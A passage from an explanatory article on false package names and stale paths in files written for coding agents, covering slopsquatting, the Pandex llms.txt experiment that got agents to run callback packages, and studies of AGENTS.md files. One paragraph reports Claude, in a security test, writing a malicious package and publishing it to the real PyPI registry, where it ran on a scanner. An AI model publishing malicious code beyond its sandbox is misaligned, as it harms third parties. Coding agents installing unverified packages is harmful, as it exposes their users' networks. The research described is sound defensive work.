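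Two packages with similar names do exist. Facebook's jscodeshift rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and the React team's react-codemod does the same for programs built with React, a library for web interfaces. Eriksen's explanation is that a model blended the two names. This is convincing, but it is an inference, because nobody has published a record of the session in which it happened.

Eriksen traced the name to a single commit of 17 October 2025 in wshobson/agents, a collection of plugins for coding agents. The commit added 47 skill files, which Eriksen describes as model-generated and apparently unreviewed. At least two of them, one on modernizing React code and one on upgrading dependencies, contained commands like this:

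```
npx react-codeshift --transform=react-codeshift/transforms/new-jsx-transform.js ./src
```

The path after `--transform` resembles the paths of real rewriting tools, so the command could look right even to someone who has used them.

### One error in 237 repositories

By 14 January 2026, the command was in 237 repositories, none of them a major project. Eriksen traced them all to the October commit. The command had spread almost entirely through forking, which copies a whole repository on GitHub. About 100 forks still had the skill file in its original folder. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and a few people had moved it to other folders. There was a Japanese translation, and in one repository somebody had replaced `npx` with `bunx`, which does the same job.

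A GitHub search for the react-codeshift command found 215 files. Someone who forked the collection for a different skill also copied the command, and may never have opened the file containing it. To a person or an agent checking whether the tool was real, however, the search result would look like wide use.

Copies are evidence that a command works only if people are more likely to copy working commands than broken ones. If people copy both equally often because they don't run either, another 236 copies add no evidence. The 237 repositories all contained the same untested guess, whereas 237 people who had each run the command and written it down separately would have been very strong evidence. The refund function had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its docstring and test agreed with the code only because they came from it.

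Editing the text didn't expose the mistake either. The person or model that translated the file had to process the line but kept the false name. The person who switched to `bunx` changed the word next to the name and also left the name as it was.

### Who downloaded the package

On 14 January, Eriksen published an empty package named react-codeshift on npm, mainly to stop an attacker from claiming the name. The package had about 74 downloads that day, according to npm, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days.

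According to Eriksen, a new package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that mirror the registry, and none afterwards. Eriksen concludes that the later downloads came from agents following the skill files. But npm's count doesn't show who made them. A developer could have copied the command from a skill file by hand, or a scanner could have arrived late.

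Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* recounts a security test in which Anthropic's Claude found a document with instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude wrote a malicious package and uploaded it under that name to PyPI, the real public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 legitimate systems downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to analyse them, and the malicious code ran there. So proof that a package ran doesn't show that an agent followed a document's instructions to install it.

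The small but steady number of downloads suggests that somebody was using the command, and agents are a plausible source because the command was in files written for them. But 12 downloads in five days is weak evidence. Eriksen also writes that agents simply accept the confirmation prompt npx shows before downloading anything, but gives no session logs showing this.

For the three months before the registration, nobody could have counted attempts this way, because there was nothing to download.

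### Unclaimed names in llms.txt files

A larger investigation, reported in the press in early September 2026, did identify some of the programs behind the installs. Schneier (2026) quotes a news report about it in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files (the second is a longer version of the first). Of these, 120 files (about 1.5%), each on a different site, contained at least one unregistered package or domain name.

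Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the startup as Pandex. It puts the number of files at 8,565, so one of the two accounts probably has a typo. It also counts 237 outdated or mistaken references, coincidentally the same as the number of repositories in the react-codeshift case. The packages belonged to six registries, including npm and PyPI. Some of the domains had expired, and others were abandoned addresses on web-hosting services. An unclaimed domain can be as dangerous as an unclaimed package, because many installation instructions download a script from a website and run it immediately.

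The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. One came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups.

Each package also recorded its chain of parent processes, meaning the program that started it, the program that started that one, and so on. A chain might show that a coding agent opened a command line, which started npm, which ran the package. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes all appeared in these chains. These records are much better evidence than Eriksen's download counts, because they show that the code ran and that agents were involved in at least some of the installs.

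The published accounts don't include the number of contacts that involved an agent. They also don't show that every agent got the package name from an llms.txt file, since some could have read the same command on an ordinary documentation page. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said in an interview that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". Some agents evidently installed the packages, but the experiment couldn't count those that read the same instructions and declined, because an agent that installs nothing never contacts the server.

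Tom's Hardware also reports that the team found one case in which somebody had already used the trick with real malware.

### Clerk's unclaimed command

The researchers' favourite example involves Clerk, a company that provides sign-in systems for web applications. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes them as writing that the command "looked exactly like something the vendor would ship", because it came from the vendor's own instruction file. Only the name in the registry was missing. The quotation doesn't include the command, but an earlier copy of Clerk's documentation contains one that fits:

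```
npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection
```

This command starts a real tool that adds missing sign-in checks to an application. The tool comes inside a package with a different name, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, which developers install in an earlier step of the documentation. If a developer has followed that step, npx finds the tool in the project and the command works. Otherwise npx looks in the registry for a package called `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, and, if this was the researchers' example, nobody had registered one. An agent could easily trigger this registry lookup by retrieving only the passage with the command, or by running the command in the wrong folder.

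So the command wasn't a hallucination. Its author could have tested it on a machine with the plugin installed and seen it work. A later copy of Clerk's documentation has a safer version:

```
npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection
```

The added flag makes npx get the tool from Clerk's own package. The `@clerk/` prefix is an npm scope, a namespace owned by one account or organization, so outsiders can't publish packages in it.

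Hertz contrasts cases like these with prompt injection, which is deliberate. An attacker can also plant a false package name in documentation, but in these cases whoever wrote the instruction may have meant no harm, and the danger arises when someone else registers the name.

### Who wrote the 120 files

None of these accounts shows that a model wrote any of the 120 files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as one possible reason for the unregistered names, along with human error, copying mistakes, and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. It doesn't give the number of names for each reason.

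Most llms.txt files seem to come from templates rather than a chatbot. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files and found that 68% came from templates, mostly those of website builders and plugins. The website builder Wix alone produced 41% of the total. Only 1.43% showed signs of being copied from a chat window, most often an unfilled placeholder such as "[Insert company name]". Another 287 files still had the reference markers that ChatGPT leaves when someone copies its answer out of the browser.

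Models must have written more than 1.43% of the files, because carefully pasted answers leave no trace, and neither do coding agents that write directly to a file. Common Crawl's sample also includes large numbers of small business sites and parked domains, which are very different from the corporate sites that Pandex scanned. The analysis therefore can't show who wrote the 120 files, but it does make it risky to assume that a model wrote a file just because the file was meant for AI systems.

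Common Crawl also cites a study by Ahrefs, a web-analytics company, which found that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests during the study period. An unregistered package name is harmless in a file that no agent reads. The files that agents read probably include many from software companies, because coding agents have reason to look up installation instructions.

### Why models invent the same names

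To exploit an invented package name, an attacker has to register it before the victim tries to install it. Attackers can predict some of these names because a model often invents the same name more than once, and different models often invent the same ones. Registering names that models are likely to invent is called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave 39,969 programming questions to each of five models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the rest. Churilov extracted the package names from the answers and looked them up in npm and PyPI. These names came directly from the models, without a document in between.

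In Churilov's April 2026 test, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were hallucinations, depending on the model. The better models of 2024 had about the same rate when Spracklen and colleagues asked them the same questions for *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). Newer models have come out since Churilov's test, and an agent that can search a package registry might avoid many of these mistakes.

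All five models invented the same 104 package names. An earlier version of the paper gave the number as 127, and that figure spread. *5 AI Coding Tools Invented the Same 127 Fake Packages* (2026), a news item from July, repeated it and added that 53 of the names were still open to registration. In November, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and corrected the figure.

The stored data contained 139 shared names, not 127. Churilov removed 35, of which 26 came from correct Python code that referred to a package by its import name, which can differ from the name used to install it. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write `import yaml`. Five more names belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error, and three remained uncertain. Churilov didn't recalculate the 53. The news item reported the paper accurately at the time, but an agent that retrieves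 the item today will get a number that its source has withdrawn.

The shared names make up about 5% of the 2,282 distinct names that the models invented, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or 42%. An attacker could therefore cover many of the hallucinated mentions by registering a short list of names. Running all the questions cost Churilov about $1,160.

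Churilov suggests two reasons why models produce the same nonexistent names. One is that they learn from much of the same public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name. The other is that models apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Ember, a library for web applications, has modules with names like `@ember/service`, and models use these names in install commands even though Ember ships the modules only inside its main package, much as Clerk ships its tool inside the plugin. Outsiders can't exploit this case, because Ember owns the `@ember` scope. More than half of the 104 names were one character away from the name of a real package.

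A second model suggesting the same package is therefore weak evidence that the package exists, because both models may have learned the same mistake from the same tutorials. Churilov measured which names models produce but didn't ask one model to check another's suggestions, so a direct question might get a better answer. Looking the package up in the registry takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on either model's training data.

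### How often someone else claims the name

About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) had been registered. One of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may belong to attackers, and others to researchers doing what Eriksen did or to developers who liked the name.

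Churilov also uploaded the list of shared names to a public repository by mistake on 30 April 2026, and it stayed there until 7 November. This allowed a comparison with similar, unpublished names that only four of the models had invented. None of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones were registered, so there is no sign that the leak attracted attackers. However, few people seem to have seen the list, and the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large effect.

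A rate of 1% in six months is reassuring for any single name, but less so for one in a command copied into hundreds of repositories, because an attacker can search for such names, as Eriksen did. At least 23 of the model-suggested package names in Churilov's data had also once hosted malware that the registries later took down.

### Checking the name and its owner

The obvious precaution is to look up a package before putting its name in a document or running an install command. If npm or PyPI has no package of that name, the name may be invented or misspelled, or the package may be private to one company. A private name is also a risk, because an outsider who registers it publicly can sometimes get the company's tools to download the outsider's package instead.

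Finding a package proves much less. On 13 January 2026, a lookup would have shown that react-codeshift did not exist. A day later, it would have found a package by that name, but the skill files were still wrong because no such tool existed. Eriksen's package was harmless, but a malicious one would also have passed the check. As long as nobody registers invented names, a package's existence is decent evidence that its name is real. Once people register names because models invent them, existence is no longer good evidence, since the names models invent most often become the most likely to be registered.

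The same weakness affects attempts to train models not to invent packages. Churilov describes one such method, by Spracklen and other colleagues, that uses the registry to decide which names are real. Its developers acknowledge that an attacker can get the training process to treat an invented name as valid by registering it first. A simple lookup on npm also still finds 13 of the 23 names with a malware history, because the registry replaced the removed packages with placeholders.

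The package's publication date is a better clue. Churilov counted a name as a hallucination if its package first appeared after the model had suggested it, even if the package existed by the time of the check. Readers can apply the same test to a document. The skill files date from October 2025 and the package from January 2026, so whoever or whatever wrote the files can't have used the package. The test has limits, because a company may document a tool shortly before releasing it, and an attacker may register a likely name before any document mentions it.

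It also matters who owns the name. The publisher of react-codeshift should be Facebook, the React team, or at least someone their documentation points to, and Eriksen was none of these. Scopes make ownership easier to check, since any package whose name starts with `@clerk/` comes from Clerk. A company can also register the bare name of each command it documents, so that nobody else can. The owner of a domain has to keep renewing it for as long as old instructions point there.

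Agents don't seem to be good at this check yet. In *AI Coding Agents Cannot Tell Good Setup Instructions from Malicious Ones*, guillermopower reports that agents corrected misspelled names of famous packages in nearly every run, but almost always installed from untrusted registries. This makes sense if the models have memorized the famous names and don't examine where a package comes from. Memorized names are little help with an obscure name like clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, which has no famous original to compare it with.

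A package name can change hands after someone writes the document, so checking its owner once isn't enough. Developers can partly protect themselves with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. But an npx command for a package outside the project normally fetches the current version, so the agent, or the person approving its commands, has to check the owner again before running it.

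## How often context files disagree with the code: 3,346 projects

Context files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md mostly refer to folders, files and functions in the same repository, whereas install commands usually refer to something outside the project. A program can therefore check many of the statements in context files. Ghimire and Damian did this for 3,346 open-source projects and replayed each project's history to see when the errors began.

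### 41,090 paths

A path claim mentions a folder or file in the repository, as in "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". A script collected these claims from paths formatted as code and from folder diagrams, skipping web addresses, package names, placeholders and paths ignored by Git. It then looked for each path in the project as it stood in early 2026. The matching was lenient, so a path could still match if a context file describing one package in a large repository left out the first part.

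The script collected 41,090 claims and couldn't find the path for 2,182 of them (5.3%). Many of these weren't mistakes. Ghimire reviewed 180 of the missing paths, chosen at random, and judged 76 (42%) to be real errors. Of the others, 53 weren't repository paths at all, 20 were placeholders or examples, 18 were misreadings by the script, and 13 were generated or ignored files. The estimated error rate is therefore

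5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2%

with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.6%. A check of 100 paths that the script had found turned up only one wrong claim, so the lenient matching probably hid few errors.

For READMEs in the same projects, the script couldn't find 12.2% of paths. Only 29% of those were real errors, because READMEs often show paths in the user's own project, so the error rate was 3.5%. Ghimire and Damian treat the two kinds of file as about equally accurate. Context files still contain more wrong paths in total, roughly 900 compared with 65, because they mention about 22 times as many paths.

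These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a path. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, checked 452 of the most-starred GitHub repositories with a script and couldn't resolve 32.45% of the path-like references in their context files. The script also collected bare file names but looked for them only at the top of the repository or beside the context file, so it counted files in any other folder as missing. The strictest count, which requires a slash and excludes build folders, gives 18.79%. Gholinejad, whose paper also presents a tool for catching outdated project knowledge, didn't estimate how many of the unresolved references were real errors. The 2.2% figure is a better guide to wrong paths because it allows for false alarms.

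### How long a wrong path stays

To measure drift, Ghimire and Damian followed 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, including some that later edits removed. Over a median of 1.7 months, 1,151 of them (2.6%) went stale because the path disappeared. At that rate, about one claim per 100 goes stale each month. If the rate stayed constant, about 11% would go stale within a year, though nobody has followed them for that long.

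By the end of the study, someone had removed or corrected 706 of the 1,151 stale claims (61%). About 430 of those fixes (61%) came in the same commit that moved or deleted the path, so those claims were never out of date in any saved version of the project. Three quarters of the fixes came on the same day, and only 8% took more than 30 days. The remaining 445 claims were still there at the end, a median of 59 days after the path had gone.

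A stale path usually gets fixed immediately or stays for a long time. Ghimire and Damian suggest that agents may fail visibly when a path is wrong, or may update the context file themselves while moving the code, but they didn't test either explanation. The format also seems to matter. Maintainers or agents fixed 73% of stale claims in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in GitHub Copilot's instruction files.

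*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives two dated examples from large projects. For 13 days after Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to React 19, a skill file still listed the dashboard as using React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's Codex repository instructed agents to update a document that no longer existed. Maintainers corrected both files. Xu and Wu chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how long a stale line typically lasts. In Ghimire and Damian's data, about 17% of fixes took between a day and 30 days.

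The paths that went stale did so a median of 20 days after the claim was written. Ghimire and Damian conclude that staleness isn't gradual, and suggest that teams may still be reorganizing the code when they write the file. I would be careful with this conclusion, because they could observe the typical file for only 67 days, which is too short to catch a claim that goes stale after a year.

Gholinejad's snapshot gives the conclusion some support, because files that had sat unchanged through more commits didn't have more unresolved paths.

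Drift also explains less than half of the wrong paths. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the real errors in their snapshot were already wrong when they were written. Some had the wrong capitalization (`skill.md` for `SKILL.md`), some described a planned layout that nobody built, and some named files that seem to have been invented. A tool that only checks for code changes would miss all of these.

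### Rules that were never true

The dependency rules took more work to check. A keyword search produced 1,645 candidate sentences, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 357 of them as dependency rules. It translated the checkable ones into lists of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. About half of the 357 couldn't be checked, often because they named parts of the system that didn't correspond to folders. That left 184 separate rules from 115 projects. An ordinary program, not a model, then compared each rule with the import statements in the code.

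The program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, and human review confirmed 33, which is the 18% mentioned earlier. The real number is probably higher, because 5 of a sample of 40 rules that had passed were broken in ways the program had missed. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules that passed would be broken, raising the total to around 27%.

Only 4 of the 184 rules held at first and were flagged later, so rules rarely drift the way paths do. Of the 51 flagged at the start, 50 were still flagged at the end. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. One project told agents not to import `encoding/json`, Go's standard JSON library, in business code that already imported it 107 times, and the count was still 107 at the end. Another project banned MUI, a set of ready-made interface components, and added that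 "we are actively removing it". Its MUI imports fell from 132 to 74, so the code still broke the rule but was moving toward compliance.

A team can sensibly write a rule like "Do not import `encoding/json` in business code" while 107 old imports remain, because the rule tells people how to write new code. It also wrongly suggests that business code doesn't use the library. A colleague who knows about the migration won't be misled, but an agent has only the rule and whatever code it happens to open. If asked to change how the project writes dates in JSON, the agent might assume that all business code uses the approved replacement for `encoding/json`, edit only that, and miss the 107 places that still import the old library.

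A description can also be mistaken for an instruction. Xu and Wu point out that "Use print() for progress messages" sounds like a command but may only record what the code did when someone wrote the line. If the team later switches to a logging library, the description becomes false but still reads as a command. Agent software passes both descriptions and commands to the model as instructions, and the grammar doesn't show which is which.

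Ghimire and Damian recommend writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the Go project, an entry might read, "New business code must not import `encoding/json`. Older files still do; we are replacing them."

New violations were rare. Among 7,480 later commits that touched code covered by a rule, review confirmed that 14 broke one. Five came from the 1,728 commits with signs of agent involvement (0.29%) and nine from the rest (0.16%). These are too few violations to show whether agents break rules more often.

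### From 2.2% of paths to 23% of repositories

*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports a rate that looks much worse, with potentially stale references in 82 of 356 repositories (23.0%) randomly sampled from the same parent dataset.

An existing README checker extracted anything that looked like a file path or the name of a function, constant, library or script from each current context file. It then searched for these names and paths in two versions of the source code, the one from when the context file first appeared and the current one. A reference counts as stale if it appears in the earlier version but not in the current one. For example, a CLAUDE.md file in Dagu, a tool for running workflows, still mentioned the function `runDAGs` after it had disappeared from the code.

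The checker confirmed that 18,048 names had been in the code at the start, and flagged 230 of them (1.27%) as stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged that 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were ambiguous. Some false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the code. The method also misses names that never existed and names that were added to the context file in a later edit and then went stale. Treude and Baltes therefore call the 23.0% a "feasibility signal" rather than a precise estimate.

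Much of the apparent gap between 2.2% and 23.0% comes from counting claims in one study and repositories in the other. If a project makes *n* claims, and each has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the probability that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ghimire and Damian's projects average 41,090 / 3,346 ≈ 12.3 path claims each. With an error rate of 2.2%, that gives

1 − 0.978¹²·³ ≈ 0.24

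If errors were independent, about 24% of projects would have at least one wrong path, even though 98% of the paths are right. This is close to Treude and Baltes's 23.0% only by coincidence. The 24% includes paths that never existed, which their method can't detect, while the 23.0% includes false alarms and many names that aren't paths.

Real errors aren't independent, either. The same formula, applied to everything each study flagged, predicts far more affected projects than the researchers found:

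| | Ghimire and Damian | Treude and Baltes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items flagged | 5.3% | 1.27% |
| Average items per project | 12.3 | 50.7 |
| Projects with a flagged item, if independent | 49% | 48% |
| Projects with a flagged item, observed | 28% | 23.0% |

Part of the difference arises because context files vary in length. Among projects with any path claims, the median number was nine, and a short file has fewer chances to be wrong. Errors also cluster, because renaming one folder can break every path that runs through it, and a team that neglects one line has probably neglected others. The true share of projects with a wrong path is therefore probably below 24%.

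The 2.2% is more relevant to an agent following a single path, although the paths agents use most may be more or less accurate than average. The share of affected projects matters more to a maintainer deciding whether to check a context file. Neither number measures how much harm a wrong line does. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines that harm using three real stale lines.

### Files that nobody changes

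A context file is more likely to fall out of date if nobody edits it. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Only 217 of the repositories had AI configuration files, and 73.8% of those files never changed after their first commit. The count includes tool settings, saved commands and definitions of specialized agents, which may need less updating than a description of the code. The records cover about 14 months, up to February 2026, so the newest files had little time to change.

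Public projects seem to edit their files more, so the company figure shouldn't be generalized to all context files. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular, active repositories and treated each project's main AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set of instructions. Projects had edited 81.8% of these sets after creating them. In Ghimire and Damian's broader sample, 38% of context files had never changed. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files they analysed.

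An instruction to run `pnpm test` can stay correct for years, so an unchanged context file isn't necessarily wrong. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 100 popular projects had a context file with only one commit. All 24 had continued to change their code, two of them through more than 1,500 further commits. Those changes could have made the files outdated, but the researchers didn't check whether they had.

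### What an existence check misses

Suppose the mug shop's CLAUDE.md says, "`refund_cents` in `src/refunds.py` rounds to the nearest cent." The file and the function exist, so the statement passes path and name checks. But it is false, because the function drops any fraction of a cent. The 2.2% error rate covers only whether paths exist, and neither study measured how often context files are wrong about what code does.

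Even a path claim may be only partly checked. For the claim that `src/client/` holds the React front end, the script confirms that the folder exists but not what is in it. Supabase's outdated line about React 18 would probably also have passed, because the error was in the version number. The Codex line is easier to catch because it concerned a document that no longer existed.

These checks also start from the file's contents, so they miss any new folder the file doesn't mention. They also don't compare one context file with another. Dawarich, an app for recording where its users have been, has an AGENTS.md with instructions to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, and a CLAUDE.md that requires a different tool, Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections from context files in the same project and found differing guidance in 16.1% of them. Some of these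 differences may be deliberate, because a team can want different things from different agents.

### Who wrote the context files

None of these studies separates machine-written files from human-written ones. Ghimire and Damian come closest. A quarter of their context files first appeared in a commit with a visible sign of an agent, such as a co-author line. The script couldn't find 4.9% of the paths in these files, compared with 5.5% in the others. These are raw rates, and the researchers didn't estimate the share of real errors in each group. Of the 33 rules confirmed as broken from the start, 24 (73%) came from commits without a visible sign of an agent, close to the 75% of files that first appeared in such commits.

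So there is no sign here that files linked to agents are less accurate. But agents don't always leave a record of their involvement, and a person can dictate every line of a file that an agent commits.

Zarzycki looked for more kinds of evidence, including the standard opening line that Claude Code's /init command produces, text inserted by other tools, and paragraphs shared between projects. A third of the instruction sets (33.1%) had at least one such trace or began in a commit marked as AI-assisted. Zarzycki says this evidence doesn't show whether a whole file was written by a human or a machine. Projects had edited 82.4% of the sets with a generator's signature and 81.7% of the rest, so there is little evidence that people are more likely to abandon a generated file.

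dos Santos and colleagues call their 24 single-commit files cases of "Init Fossilization", after the /init command. But their test only counts commits, so a file that someone wrote by hand and never touched again would get the same label.

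## Whether machine-written context files help agents

Zarzycki found a context file in the main folder of 26.3% of the popular, active repositories in the survey, and the companies that make coding agents recommend these files. A few wrong paths in a generated file may be acceptable if the file makes an agent much better at its job, but otherwise the project takes on the errors for little benefit.

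### Three attempts at the same task

The most direct test is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by a team from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai. The team used four pairings of agent and model, listed in the table below. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of real GitHub issues from 11 popular Python projects without developer-written context files. They also attempted 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed context files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

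Each agent tried every task once without a context file and once with a file generated by the command recommended for that agent. It also tried the new tasks once with the developers' file. An AI-text detector rated the developers' files as much less likely to be machine-written than the generated ones, though some could still contain machine-written passages.

| Agent and model | Established tasks, no file | Established tasks, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
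|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on the established tasks and 2 points on the new ones, but neither drop is statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37). The standard errors for individual agents are about 3 points on the established tasks and 4 on the new ones. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points, which isn't significant either (p = 0.21). An earlier version of the paper put that gain at about 4 points, and The Decoder's *Context files for coding agents often don't help* still gives the old figure.

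The only statistically significant difference in success is between the developers' files and the generated ones (p = 0.038). The paper describes this gap as 7%, but that seems to be a relative increase, since the averages differ by about 4 points. The gap was also one of four comparisons, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The increase in cost is much clearer. Generated files significantly raised the cost of an attempt, by 20% on the established tasks and 23% on the new ones. The developers' files also raised costs significantly. A study of this size could miss an effect on success of a few points in either direction, but it would probably have detected a large benefit.

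### Why the files cost more

The context files changed how the agents worked. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. With context files they also ran more tests, searched more of the code and read more files.

Some of that work was unnecessary for the benchmark. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2, its average cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. A maintainer might still want the extra tests, because the benchmark doesn't reward an agent for checking its work thoroughly.

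Three of the four models included an overview of the codebase in nearly all the context files they generated. With these files, agents took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without them, and GPT-5.1 Mini took more. It kept searching for the context file and rereading it, although the text was already in its context.

### When the other documentation is gone

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat what a project's documentation already covers. To test this, they generated the files as before, then deleted the other Markdown files, the example code and the contents of the docs folder. They then reran the new tasks, leaving out Claude Code to save money. Success was 2.7 points higher on average with a generated file as the only documentation than with none, and it was also higher than with the developers' files.

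This supports their explanation, but comparing −2 with +2.7 exaggerates the effect of removing the documentation. Claude Code's 8-point fall accounts for all of the original average drop. The other three agents gained 0.2 points from generated files even with the documentation present, so the fairer comparison is between 0.2 and 2.7. A gain of 2.7 points is about 11 extra solved tasks in 414 attempts, and the paper doesn't report a significance test for it.

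The models could read the documentation before the researchers deleted it, so the context files they wrote may have preserved facts that people had written down. In a project that never had documentation, a model would have only the code and its comments to work from, so its context file might help less.

Even so, the result suggests that generated files are most useful where people have the least to check them against. Suppose that, according to the mug shop's README, refunds are rounded to the nearest cent. A generated context file that repeats this adds nothing, and one containing "drops fractions by design" contradicts the README, so someone may notice. Without the README, the agent depends more on the generated file, which can be compared only with the code. The code does drop fractions, so the file would appear correct.

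*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* tested whether documentation is redundant with the code by hiding the source file that the agent had to fix. The agent's code passed 8% of the tests on average when it had only the issue, and 71% when it also had a detailed model-written description of the file. The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks with the issue and the code, and 29 when a short description was added (p = 0.22).

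Providing a description alongside the code did help when the description contained a rule that the code didn't follow. On three small codebases, a weak model went from no successes in three attempts to three out of three. But the researchers had written those descriptions by hand.

### Shorter runs with AGENTS.md

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured speed in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* and got a more favorable result. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, redo 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's own AGENTS.md. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it, a reduction of 28.64%. Median output, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), fell by 16.58%, while median input hardly changed.

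The researchers inspected 50 of the tasks and confirmed that the agent had made a real attempt, but they didn't measure whether the code was correct. They also didn't separate machine-written AGENTS.md files from human-written ones.

Both results can be true, because a file can save time without changing whether the agent succeeds. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) gives an example from opshin, a compiler whose AGENTS.md warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt was about 23% shorter. Claude Code's success rate across the whole experiment barely changed. Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, on five tasks, so it illustrates how a file could save time but doesn't establish how often one does.

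The choice of files and tasks may explain more of the difference. Lulla and colleagues kept only AGENTS.md files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They also kept only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in five files. The ETH Zurich study did not select its generated files this way, and its new tasks came from pull requests that changed 119 lines on average.

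Some disagreement remains. In the ETH Zurich study, developer-written files increased both the number of steps and the cost, including for Codex with GPT-5.2, a model closely related to the one Lulla and colleagues used. Khatri suggests that each study happened to choose tasks on which a different agent had room to improve. However, Khatri treats the agents in the ETH Zurich study as Claude-based, when only one of the four was.

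Individual runs also vary a lot. In *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), the run with AGENTS.md looked 44% slower in a first comparison on one task. After five runs per condition, the median was 9% to 10% better with the file. Griffiths tested a twelve-line file in one repository and published the result through the foundation that maintains the AGENTS.md format.

### Newer models and other evidence

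Khatri's main experiment tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models in the ETH Zurich study, on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without context and 55.6% with AGENTS.md, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With a wiki instead of AGENTS.md, the rates were 55.6% for Claude Code and 52.9% for Codex. A model had generated the wiki for two of the three projects. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was so small that it could have missed even a 30-point effect.

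Khatri also examined the near misses and found that the agents had usually made a design or coding mistake. In one, the agent retried a request after its login token failed, but the task required it to refresh the token beforehand. A general guide to the project wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that a human-written rules file cut Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while three other agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The agents used models from late 2026.

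Other evidence is more encouraging. Wang and colleagues report that the best generated documentation in their study raised an agent's success at fixing issues by 20%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that coding agents sped up development whether or not a repository had committed AI configuration files, but that the loss of quality occurred almost entirely in repositories without them. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write such files may simply be more careful in other ways.

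### Files tuned by testing

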